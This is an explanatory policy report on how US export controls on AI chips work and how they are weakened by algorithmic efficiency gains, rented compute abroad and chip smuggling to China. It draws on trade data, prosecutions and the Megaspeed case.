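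A bomb-maker needs to possess uranium, but an AI developer can rent chips in another country over the internet. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Controls that track only the hardware miss customers who use it from abroad. But renting also gives a government some control that it would lose if the chips were sold, because the owner can cut off a tenant at any time. This works only if the owner knows who the tenant is and what the tenant is doing. Unlike uranium, chips could also be designed to report their location.

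### Why a fixed limit on compute weakens

Better algorithms and data keep reducing the compute needed for a given AI ability, which is a problem for rules that set a fixed compute threshold. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

Estimates of the rate vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), one of the most recent sources, pools four estimates and gets a factor of about 2.5 a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. The estimate it relies on most measures the cost of running a model, and the other three measure the cost of training one. For training compute alone, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025)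 has a central estimate of 6, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of 2 to 6.

Most of the disagreement comes from poor data. Companies often don't publish how much compute they used, and few tests stay difficult long enough to show a trend over many years. Many estimates also leave out improvements made after the main training run, which have become very important. The highest figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which looks at how quickly later models match an ability that an earlier model reached.

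If the number of operations needed for a capability falls by a factor of three each year, one that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need 10²⁶ ÷ 3³, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴, after three years. The table applies other rates to the same example, again assuming chips that perform 10¹⁵ useful operations a second.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Operations needed after three years | Chips needed to train in 100 days |
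|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 11,600 |
| 2.5-fold (Tadepalli) | 6.4 × 10²⁴ | 740 |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 430 |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI) | 10²³ | 12 |
| 60-fold (MIRI) | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | 1, for about 5 days |

The last row is hard to believe as a steady rate. Followers can catch up quickly partly because someone else has already trained a large model they can learn from. Epoch gives the example of DistilBERT, an early case of distillation, which kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. Such gains may do little for a developer pursuing an ability that no model has yet, but they matter for nonproliferation because rogue actors would also be following others.

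Falling hardware prices add to the problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing per dollar grows about 1.3-fold a year. Combined with threefold algorithmic progress a year, this cuts the cost of a given capability 59-fold in three years, so a training run that costs $300 million today would then cost about $5 million.

A regulator could lower its limit every year to keep up. With threefold progress a year, the limit would have to fall from 10²⁶ to 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three years, and the regulator would have to watch clusters of a few hundred chips as well as those of many thousands. Each cut would bring more universities and ordinary businesses under the rule. The regulator would also have to guess the rate of progress. If it assumed threefold progress when the true rate was tenfold, its limit would be 37 times too high after three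 years.

Barnett thinks that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably also need to restrict some research, because better algorithms would otherwise keep weakening the limit. He considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse. He writes that control through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a card performing 10¹⁴ useful operations a second could train the equivalent of the 10²⁶-operation model in a 100-day run after about 11 years. With tenfold yearly gains, it would take about 5 years to reach that point. Both estimates assume that the gains continue and the card has enough memory, neither of which is certain.

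### Spreading out the training and thinking for longer

During ordinary training, the chips constantly exchange updates to the model, so developers keep them close together and connect them with very fast links. Distributed training can reduce this traffic by letting each site train its own copy of the model for a while before combining its changes with those of other sites, and by compressing the changes that sites send. If these methods become good enough, a developer could train a large model on many small clusters, each too small to attract attention.

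This weakens a limit on cluster size more than it weakens controls on chip sales, because the developer still needs about as many chips in total, or more if the method uses them less efficiently. Barnett suggests responses such as capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the size at which monitoring begins, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers. He warns that skilled adversaries might evade the internet providers' checks, and that lower limits make monitoring more intrusive.

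A second change is that models can now do better on a hard problem by working on it for longer. A limit on training compute does not account for this, because two users of the same model can get very different results depending on how much compute they use to run it. If a dangerous task takes a lot of compute to run, only the owners of large clusters can carry it out at first, so chip controls still help after a model has spread. But this protection also fades as each unit of compute does more work. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as the year before.

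### Who benefits from better algorithms

Supporters of chip controls can reply that efficiency gains also help the side with more chips. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats better algorithms as equivalent to having more chips. If one country has 1 million chips and another has 100,000, and both adopt a method that makes each chip three times as productive, the first country still has ten times as much effective compute. It can use the gain to train a better model, while the second country uses it to match an older one.

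The larger fleet may even gain more from algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared older language models with transformers, the design behind today's models, and found that the advantage of transformers grew with compute. For very small training runs, the paper suggests that ten years of algorithmic progress might have brought only a 20-fold gain, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for the field as a whole. Epoch points out that the experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ operations and that the paper extrapolated to 10²³, so the result is suggestive at best for the largest models.

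*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme version, in which better algorithms bring no lasting improvement unless training compute also grows. A country under embargo would then gain little from copying its rival's methods. But the paper also notes that developers facing a long compute shortage might look for algorithms suited to small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. The scale advantage seen so far comes from a field whose leaders had rapidly growing compute, and it might be smaller for developers who had to use less compute.

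The reply is fairly strong when the aim is to stay ahead of another great power, provided the leader can keep enough chips from its rival and the rival does not find much better methods of its own. It is weaker when the aim is to stop anyone else from reaching a particular ability. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's chips and learns the same methods immediately. If better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, the follower can match the leader's present model in about two years without more chips. If they reduce it to a tenth each year, the follower needs one year. If the follower's compute also doubles every year, the two-year delay falls to about 15 months.

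The leader will have newer models by then, which may help it defend against the follower's. That is somewhat reassuring if the danger is military inferiority, but much less so if the follower is a terrorist group and the older model was already good enough to help it make a pathogen.

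## What do export controls on AI chips forbid today?

Most American export controls require a licence rather than ban sales outright. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces the controls, issues the licences. What the controls forbid in practice depends on which sales need a licence and how willing BIS is to grant one. Both have changed several times since 2022, most recently in November 2026.

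### How an American rule reaches a chip sold in Malaysia

Suppose TSMC makes an Nvidia chip in Taiwan, and a Taiwanese company puts it in a server and sells it to a customer in Malaysia. The chip may never enter the United States, but American law still applies to it through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to some foreign-made goods if they were made using American software, technology or equipment. TSMC uses American machines, and leading chips are designed with American software, so practically every advanced AI chip falls under the rule.

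The seller then looks up the chip on the control list, which describes goods by their technical characteristics. Advanced AI chips have their own entry, 3A090, and servers that contain them have another, 4A090, so a controlled chip is still controlled when it is inside a server.

Whether a sale needs a licence depends partly on the destination. Sales to China and the other countries under a US arms embargo need one. BIS calls this group D:5, and it includes Russia, Iran and North Korea. Macau is outside the group, but the chip rules treat it the same way.

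Since November 2023 exporters have also needed a licence to supply any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the chips are going. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives the example of a Chinese cloud provider operating abroad. BIS repeated the requirement in guidance of 31 May 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that BIS had stopped enforcing a later rule, but this older requirement still applied.

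BIS also keeps an Entity List of companies and institutions that it considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. Huawei has been on it since 2019. Selling to a listed company usually requires a licence, even for goods that others can buy freely. In September 2025 BIS extended these restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but then suspended the change during a trade truce with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) set the suspension to end on 9 November 2026, and PolicyRisk's *Commerce Seeks Comments on Foreign Tech Availability Rules* lists a later notice extending it.

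None of this stopped a Malaysian company from buying AI chips for its own use. Until November 2026, the sale in the example needed no licence in practice.

### The performance line

The control list measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations it can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process, and multiplying by length makes speeds at different lengths comparable. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or about 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Both give a TPP of roughly 15,800.

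A data-centre chip needs an export licence for China if its TPP is 4,800 or more. It also needs one if its TPP is 1,600 or more and its performance density is at least 5.92, according to Fenwick's *BIS Publishes New FAQs Related to Updated Advanced Computing/Supercomputing Rules*. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

| Nvidia chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations a second | TPP | Share of the 4,800 threshold |
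|---|---|---|---|
| A100 and A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 104% |
| H100, H800 and H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 330% |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 49% |

The A800, H800 and H20 exist because of these rules. BIS issued the first version on 7 October 2022 to keep China from using leading chips for AI and supercomputers. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the controls covered the whole country because controls aimed only at military buyers would not work. Under China's policy of "military-civil fusion", the best commercial AI is available to the armed forces.

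The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it had a TPP of 4,800 or more and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia kept the processors of the A100 and H100 but slowed their connections to 400 gigabytes a second, and sold the slower versions in China as the A800 and H800. In *Where the Chips Fall*, CSIS judges that BIS put too much weight on connection speed and underestimated how far developers could get by using more chips.

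In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test, which brought the A800 and H800 under control from 17 November. It also added the density test to stop companies from avoiding the TPP limit by selling several smaller chips to use together. For example, a 400-square-millimetre chip with a TPP of 2,400 has a density of 6 and needs a licence, even though its TPP is well below the 4,800 limit.

Nvidia responded with the H20. The 2023 rule also has a lower tier, which starts at a TPP of 2,400 for chips of moderate density and 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368, and its area of about 814 square millimetres gives it a density of 2.9, so it falls just outside both tests. Companies have a strong incentive to design chips this way when a small reduction in speed lets them sell in a huge market without a licence.

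TPP also leaves out memory speed, which often limits how fast a chip can run a trained model. The H20 has only 15% of the H100's TPP, but it can move about 4 terabytes of data a second to and from its memory, compared with 3.35 for the H100. The H20 is therefore much worse than the H100 for training models, but competitive for some kinds of work with trained ones.

### From the memory rules to the H200

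The next round of controls was aimed more at China's ability to make its own AI chips. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restricted high-bandwidth memory and more types of chipmaking equipment. BIS also put 140 more organisations on the Entity List, some of them in Japan, South Korea and Singapore, partly because of the risk of diversion, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*.

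A month later, in its last week in office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion rule, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. It would have required a licence to export advanced chips almost anywhere in the world, with exemptions for about 18 close allies and limits on how many chips most other countries could import. The rule also added a control on the weights of some advanced closed models. The administration wanted to stop China from getting chips through third countries and to keep the largest AI projects in places it trusted.

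Chip companies and friendly governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. It promised a replacement but did not finalise one, which left exporters unsure how much of the old rule still applied.

The government reversed its policy on the H20 faster. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, or any chip with similar memory or connection speeds, because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. This closed the gap that TPP had left. BIS can impose such a requirement by letter, without publishing a rule. In July Nvidia said the government had promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. Officials argued that selling China a weaker chip would keep its developers dependent on American technology.

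On 8 December 2025 Trump extended this approach to the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's TPP. BIS set the terms in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), effective 15 January 2026. Chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6.5 terabytes a second still need a licence for China, but BIS now considers each application on its merits instead of presuming that it will refuse. The H200 qualifies, but Nvidia's newer B200 does not, because its TPP is about 36,000.

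The seller has to meet several conditions:

- Total sales of a chip to China, measured in TPP, may not exceed half of its sales in the United States. If Nvidia has supplied 1 million H200s to American customers, it can ship at most 500,000 to China.
- Sales to China must not delay American orders.
- The Chinese buyer must have procedures for complying with export rules, including checks on its own customers.
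- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they go to China.

The testing also lets the government take a share of the sales revenue, because Taiwan-made chips have to enter the United States on their way to China and would presumably be subject to a 25% tariff on arrival (The Computer & Internet Lawyer, *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports*, 2026). The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but a tariff on imports avoids that problem.

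Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in the bureau's announcement that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", which is as much a commercial aim as a security one. The rule does little to advance the aim of the 2022 controls, since a chip at more than three times the original limit can now go to China with a licence.

### The rule of November 2026

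On 16 November 2026 the administration announced a rule on renting chips abroad. Until then, a Chinese developer that could not buy H100s could rent them from a foreign company's data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which is unusual for an export control. Following an executive order, "super intelligence" is now the official American term for AI of any kind, not just superintelligence in the usual sense.

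The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it already binds companies, but the public can comment until 19 January 2027 and BIS may then amend it.

The rule applies to data centres "wherever located" if they serve companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes this correctly, but a summary in CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) placed the data centres in arms-embargoed countries. The difference matters because chips bound for China already needed a licence, whereas a data centre in Norway or Japan with Chinese customers may now need one for the first time.

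An exporter needs the licence if it has "knowledge" that the data centre will give such companies a significant amount of computing power, directly or indirectly. In export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, so an exporter cannot protect itself by not asking. Because indirect provision counts, the requirement still applies if a broker stands between the data centre and the Chinese customer.

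The threshold is 12 million TPP, summed over all the chips that such customers can use. That equals about 758 H100s, at 15,824 TPP each, or 333 of the newer B200s. Running at 40% of their top speed, 758 H100s would take over ten years to perform the 10²⁶ operations in the earlier example of a large training run, or about a year to perform 10²⁵. Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough chips to adapt existing models or train small ones, but not to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. Like any fixed limit on compute, the threshold will become less restrictive as algorithms improve.

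Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that BIS adds together the chips in "linked" data centres, meaning sites that share resources and work as a unified whole. An operator therefore cannot get under the threshold by dividing one cluster between two buildings. The usual exception for foreign products with only a small share of American content does not apply. The firm expects the industry to comment on both the threshold and the method of adding up sites.

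A data centre that already has its chips also comes under the rule if it starts renting more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies, and its owner or operator then needs a licence. Data centres that were doing so before the rule appeared must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Because the licence must be granted by then, a slow review could end the service. Shipments already on their way get a conditional 30-day grace period. BIS will review applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users.

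The second part of the rule affects the sale in Malaysia, because exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips there or to Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports, which Stan says are monthly. The exemption favours American cloud companies over local ones, but it does not cover the separate limit on serving Chinese customers.

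The rule also requires data centres, chip factories and exporters to carry out "robust due diligence", including finding out who owns or controls their customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) already required factories and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced processors are restricted AI chips unless they can establish otherwise, for example because the designer has the bureau's approval. The new rule gives designers in countries that face a licence requirement fewer ways to overcome this presumption, which makes it harder for a Chinese company to order chips from TSMC through a design firm in Singapore, for example.

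The rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion rule, including its control on model weights, so the United States no longer has a specific export control on the weights of advanced models. The rule includes a warning that countries which tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the export control system. In July 2026, however, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it was easing controls for the United Arab Emirates.

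The following examples show how the rules now apply to different transactions.

| Transaction | Is a licence needed? |
|---|---|
| H200s for a company in Shanghai | Yes, on the terms of January 2026 |
| B200s for a company in Shanghai | Yes, and BIS presumes that it will refuse |
| 1,000 H100s for a German company's data centre in Germany, for German customers | No |
| The same data centre, renting all 1,000 to a Chinese AI developer | Yes |
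| The same data centre, running a Chinese online shop's recommendations | No |
| H100s for a Malaysian company in Malaysia | Yes, since 19 November 2026 |
| H100s for an American company's data centre in Malaysia, with no Chinese customers | No, if the exporter files reports |
| A data centre in the United States, renting 1,000 H100s to a Chinese AI developer | No |

### Renting chips inside the United States

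The last row follows from how BIS wrote the rule. The agency concluded in 2009 that renting out computing power is not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The new rule narrows that position by regulating the export of chips, or their transfer within a foreign country, when the purpose is to serve a Chinese company. Export law counts a change of use or user abroad as a transfer, so BIS can regulate a foreign data centre even if its chips never move. But a chip that an American company buys and installs in Texas has not left the country, so there is no export or transfer to regulate. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, point out that Chinese companies can even build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

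The Remote Access Security Act (RASA) is meant to close this gap. It would let BIS control foreigners' access to restricted goods over the internet much as it controls shipments. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that BIS needs the law because its present authority over cloud computing is unclear. The law would also make the November rule easier to defend in court. IAPS thinks the Senate version, S. 3519, defines cloud services too narrowly.

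The House of Representatives passed RASA on 12 January 2026 (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*), and the Senate referred it to its banking committee. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the new bill as bipartisan but notes resistance from industry groups and foreign governments. On 4 December 2026, Nanos and colleagues still listed it as upcoming legislation. If the Senate doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

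### Chipmaking machines and the allies

The October 2022 rule also restricted American chipmaking equipment and components, and barred Americans from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips without a licence. But the Dutch company ASML and Japanese companies such as Tokyo Electron make many of the machines that an advanced factory needs. If American companies alone had stopped selling, Chinese factories could have bought more from Dutch and Japanese suppliers.

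Japan began requiring licences to export 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. The Netherlands had already kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China, and in September 2023 it began requiring licences to export the more advanced of ASML's older-generation machines. Neither country's rules name China, though it is clearly their main target. The China Project's *The latest U.S. chip export controls* describes the October 2023 US rules as bringing US controls into line with the Dutch and Japanese ones.

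The United States could have used the foreign direct product rule to impose its own limits on ASML and Tokyo Electron, since their machines contain or depend on American technology. In December 2024 it extended the rule to more foreign equipment but exempted the Netherlands, Japan and other countries that had comparable controls. The exemptions rewarded allies for cooperating and let them decide on licences themselves, but an ally can be more lenient than Washington would like, for example by allowing spare parts and servicing for machines that Chinese factories already own.

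The MATCH Act would put more pressure on allies to adopt American restrictions on equipment and, if they refused, would apply American rules to their companies. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June also supports stronger controls, on the grounds that the United States and its allies lead in the equipment and software needed for advanced chips. Like RASA, the MATCH Act had not become law by 4 December. Passing it could close gaps between American and allied rules, but it might also make the Dutch and Japanese governments less willing to help enforce limits they had not chosen.

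## How many restricted chips reach China anyway?

Chinese companies get advanced American-designed chips in three ways. They buy chips that BIS permits, rent chips in other countries, and obtain restricted chips moved to China without a licence, which is called diversion or smuggling.

Permitted sales, diversion and remote use each call for a different remedy. If Washington thinks permitted sales are too large, it can refuse licences or lower the performance limit. Stopping diversion takes investigators, customs officers and sellers who check their customers. Neither remedy affects a chip that stays lawfully in Malaysia while a Chinese company uses it over the internet. To restrict that use, the rules have to bind the data centre's owner or supplier, as the November 2026 rule tries to do.

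### Permitted sales and rented chips

Permitted sales are the easiest to count. Between the H20's introduction in 2024 and the licence requirement of April 2025, China imported almost $18 billion worth of them, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). That was equal to about 220,000 H100s in processing speed, a unit that analysts call H100-equivalents. The later H200 licences have mattered less. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the January rule could allow up to 1 million chips. By November only about 40,000 had entered mainland China, by the estimate of Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*

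Rented chips are the hardest to count because they never enter China and so do not appear in its trade statistics. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026), Cassia King starts with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025, then subtracts sales to China, sales to companies that do not offer cloud services, and the compute set aside for leading American laboratories. That leaves about 9 million for customers anywhere to rent. Chinese customers certainly use far less, but King thinks rental could add over 60% to China's compute.

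Some remote users travel to the country where the chips are. In 2025 Malaysia's government looked into a report that Chinese engineers had flown in with hard drives full of data to build AI models in Malaysian data centres (Fortune, 2025).

The November rule already seems to be affecting this channel. Nanos and colleagues, who write for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, cite reports that data centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips and that banks have paused loans for related projects. Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

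### Estimates from known cases

One way to estimate diversion is to add up the documented cases. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. It also traced 50 shipments, together worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. These numbers are tiny because C4ADS counted only chips that documents mention explicitly, and smugglers have good reason to leave them out.

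Other researchers therefore try to estimate undetected smuggling. CNAS (2025) extrapolated from known cases to a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the median, smuggled chips would have supplied about 10% of China's training compute and 6% of the compute it used to run models.

Epoch AI's estimate, published in April 2026, is the most detailed. It approaches the same quantity from two directions:

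- **Diversion.** Epoch lists the chips that indictments and journalists say left the lawful supply chain in 2024 and 2025. It discounts the total for false or exaggerated allegations, then scales it up for cases that no one has discovered. The median is about 530,000 H100-equivalents.
- **Resale.** Epoch multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each one probably handles, and adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median is about 700,000.

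Combining the two gives an estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025 (90% interval 290,000 to 1.6 million), roughly a third of China's total compute.

Most of the uncertainty about diversion comes from the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch puts between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%. If genuine known cases amount to 150,000 H100-equivalents, the true total would be 1.5 million at a 10% detection rate, 600,000 at 25%, and about 190,000 at 80%. Epoch bases its median partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, which is a reasonable analogy but not evidence about chips.

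The total for known cases, 282,000 H100-equivalents, also depends heavily on two of them. The alleged diversion of Super Micro servers accounts for about 141,000, and Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, accounts for another 111,000. No court has ruled on either case. If all of Megaspeed's chips turned out to be where they should be, the total would fall by two-fifths.

Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimated a median of 452,000 H100-equivalents for the same two years. The three estimates are not independent, so their similarity is less reassuring than it seems. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch took several of its assumptions about the resale market from the same CNAS study.

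### Evidence from trade records

Customs statistics offer a separate check. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Diversion would explain the gap well. A Malaysian exporter without a permit has a reason to mislabel the goods, but the importer has less reason to do so because Chinese law does not forbid the sale of these chips.

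Malaysian customs officers have caught such shipments. In June 2026 they seized 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur airport that were described in their papers as "computer components". The servers were worth 52.9 million ringgit (about $13 million), according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026), which uses Singapore dollars in its headline. In October customs officers intercepted another $12.2 million worth, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Together, the two seizures were worth less than 1% of the gap that Juniewicz found.

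Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis give a much larger estimate. They write that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity have ended up in China. This figure rests largely on the firm's private supply-chain data. In December 2026 they added public evidence from trade statistics, from which they infer a value of at least about $11 billion for 2026.

The most striking number from Nanos and colleagues is that China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Taiwan records the country it ships a server to, while China records the country that made it. If a server goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia and China records an import from Taiwan. The mismatch therefore shows that many Taiwanese servers reach China through other countries, but not how many are AI servers,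 because ordinary servers share the same customs code and can legally take the same route. Nanos and colleagues acknowledge both points.

Their argument about prices is stronger. The servers traded through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each in 2026, while an ordinary server usually costs a few tens of thousands of dollars at most. A server with eight AI chips can cost $400,000. Malaysian records valued one recent import of Nvidia's GB300 chips at about $45,000 per chip, or $360,000 for eight.

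The ordinary servers in the category do not change the result much. If they cost $20,000 each and AI servers cost $450,000, an average price of $400,000 means AI servers make up 88% of the units and over 99% of the value.

A high price doesn't prove that a shipment was illegal. Licensed H200s are expensive too, and the January rule requires them to pass through an American laboratory, so in trade data they could look like the re-exports from the United States that SemiAnalysis believes are the largest source. But at an assumed price of $35,000 each, 40,000 H200s would account for only $1.4 billion of the $11 billion. A bigger doubt is how much of the $11 billion entered China, since Nanos and colleagues describe only "many" of the shipments as direct imports.

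### What 1.5 gigawatts would amount to

The number of chips depends on how much power each one needs. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts 1.5 gigawatts into as many as 1.5 million chips, or 1 kilowatt per chip. That is probably too little, because the rest of the server, the network and the cooling also use electricity. Including these, the table assumes about 1.4 kilowatts for an H100 and 2 kilowatts for the newer B200, which is roughly 2.5 times as fast as the H100.

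| If all the chips were | Power per chip | Number of chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s | 1.4 kW | 1.1 million | 1.1 million |
| B200s | 2 kW | 750,000 | 1.9 million |

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total compute at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million), including compute rented abroad. SemiAnalysis's figure would be about 40% to 70% of the central estimate. The comparison is loose because the figures may cover different periods and ChinaTalk's total may omit some smuggled chips.

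The public evidence supports a figure somewhat below 1.5 gigawatts. Epoch's median estimate is about 466,000 chips smuggled through 2025, which would draw roughly 0.7 gigawatts. If the whole $11 billion were spent on chips at $45,000 each, it would add about 240,000 chips and 0.5 gigawatts in 2026, for a combined 1.2 gigawatts. SemiAnalysis's total is therefore plausible and well within Epoch's margin of error, but higher than outsiders can currently confirm.

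Smuggling on this scale matters much more to China than to the world's balance of compute. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

### The prosecutions

*Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes four American federal cases since 2025 that follow much the same pattern of shell companies and false paperwork. Most of the cases on Epoch's list are fairly small. A plea deal in one of them, involving the company Hao Global, covers 1,776 H100s that prosecutors believe reached China.

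In a far larger case, prosecutors in March 2026 charged a co-founder of Super Micro, an American server maker, with smuggling AI servers to China. They allege that employees sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of that to China, over about two months in 2025, but it alleges that brokers diverted most of the servers and that the front company could not have stored or used what it was buying.

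Grunewald reports that the buyer was OBON, a Bangkok firm, and that the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity in a country with only a few hundred. Someone could have noticed this before the servers shipped. In most of the alleged cases, he writes, a little-known company orders and receives far more chips than it has any clear use for. In Singapore, the chief executive of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in the region, also faces smuggling charges and has pleaded not guilty.

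### Megaspeed

Megaspeed's case shows how hard it can be to tell rental from diversion. From 2023 to November 2025, the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, and rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. That was generally legal as long as Megaspeed was not itself Chinese. But Alibaba reportedly lent it money and took its Malaysian business as collateral, and reporters who visited its Singapore office heard that most of its directors lived in China. If its ultimate parent were Chinese, its suppliers would have needed licences from November 2023 onward.

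American officials also suspect that some of the chips went to China. The Commerce Department opened an inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). The next month, federal agents inspected Megaspeed in person and Nvidia put it on a "no sell" list. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

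When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, it found about 86,000 chips but could not find the other 50,000. Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of the missing chips in other warehouses, but did not give a number. Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed hardware.

Malaysian trade records show Megaspeed importing at least 17,544 GB300s, worth about $787 million, in November 2025, five months after Nvidia says it stopped all sales. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports Nvidia's explanation that the Commerce Department has since allowed it to send parts and replacements. Spare parts seem unlikely to account for $787 million in one month, though the chips might have come from an earlier order or another supplier.

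Megaspeed denies smuggling any chips. As of 11 November 2026, no one had reported charges against it or Nvidia, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). There is strong evidence that Megaspeed gave Chinese companies access to a very large number of chips, but the evidence that it shipped chips to China is mostly a gap in an inventory.

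### What the enforcers can check

BIS is small for this work. In 2025 it had a budget of about $191 million and fewer than 600 staff to license and police exports of every kind of civilian technology with military uses. The servers in the Super Micro case alone are worth about 13 times that budget. Congress raised the budget to about $235 million for 2026. GZERO Media noted that Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary under Biden, had earlier blamed budget constraints when reporters found banned chips on sale in Shenzhen.

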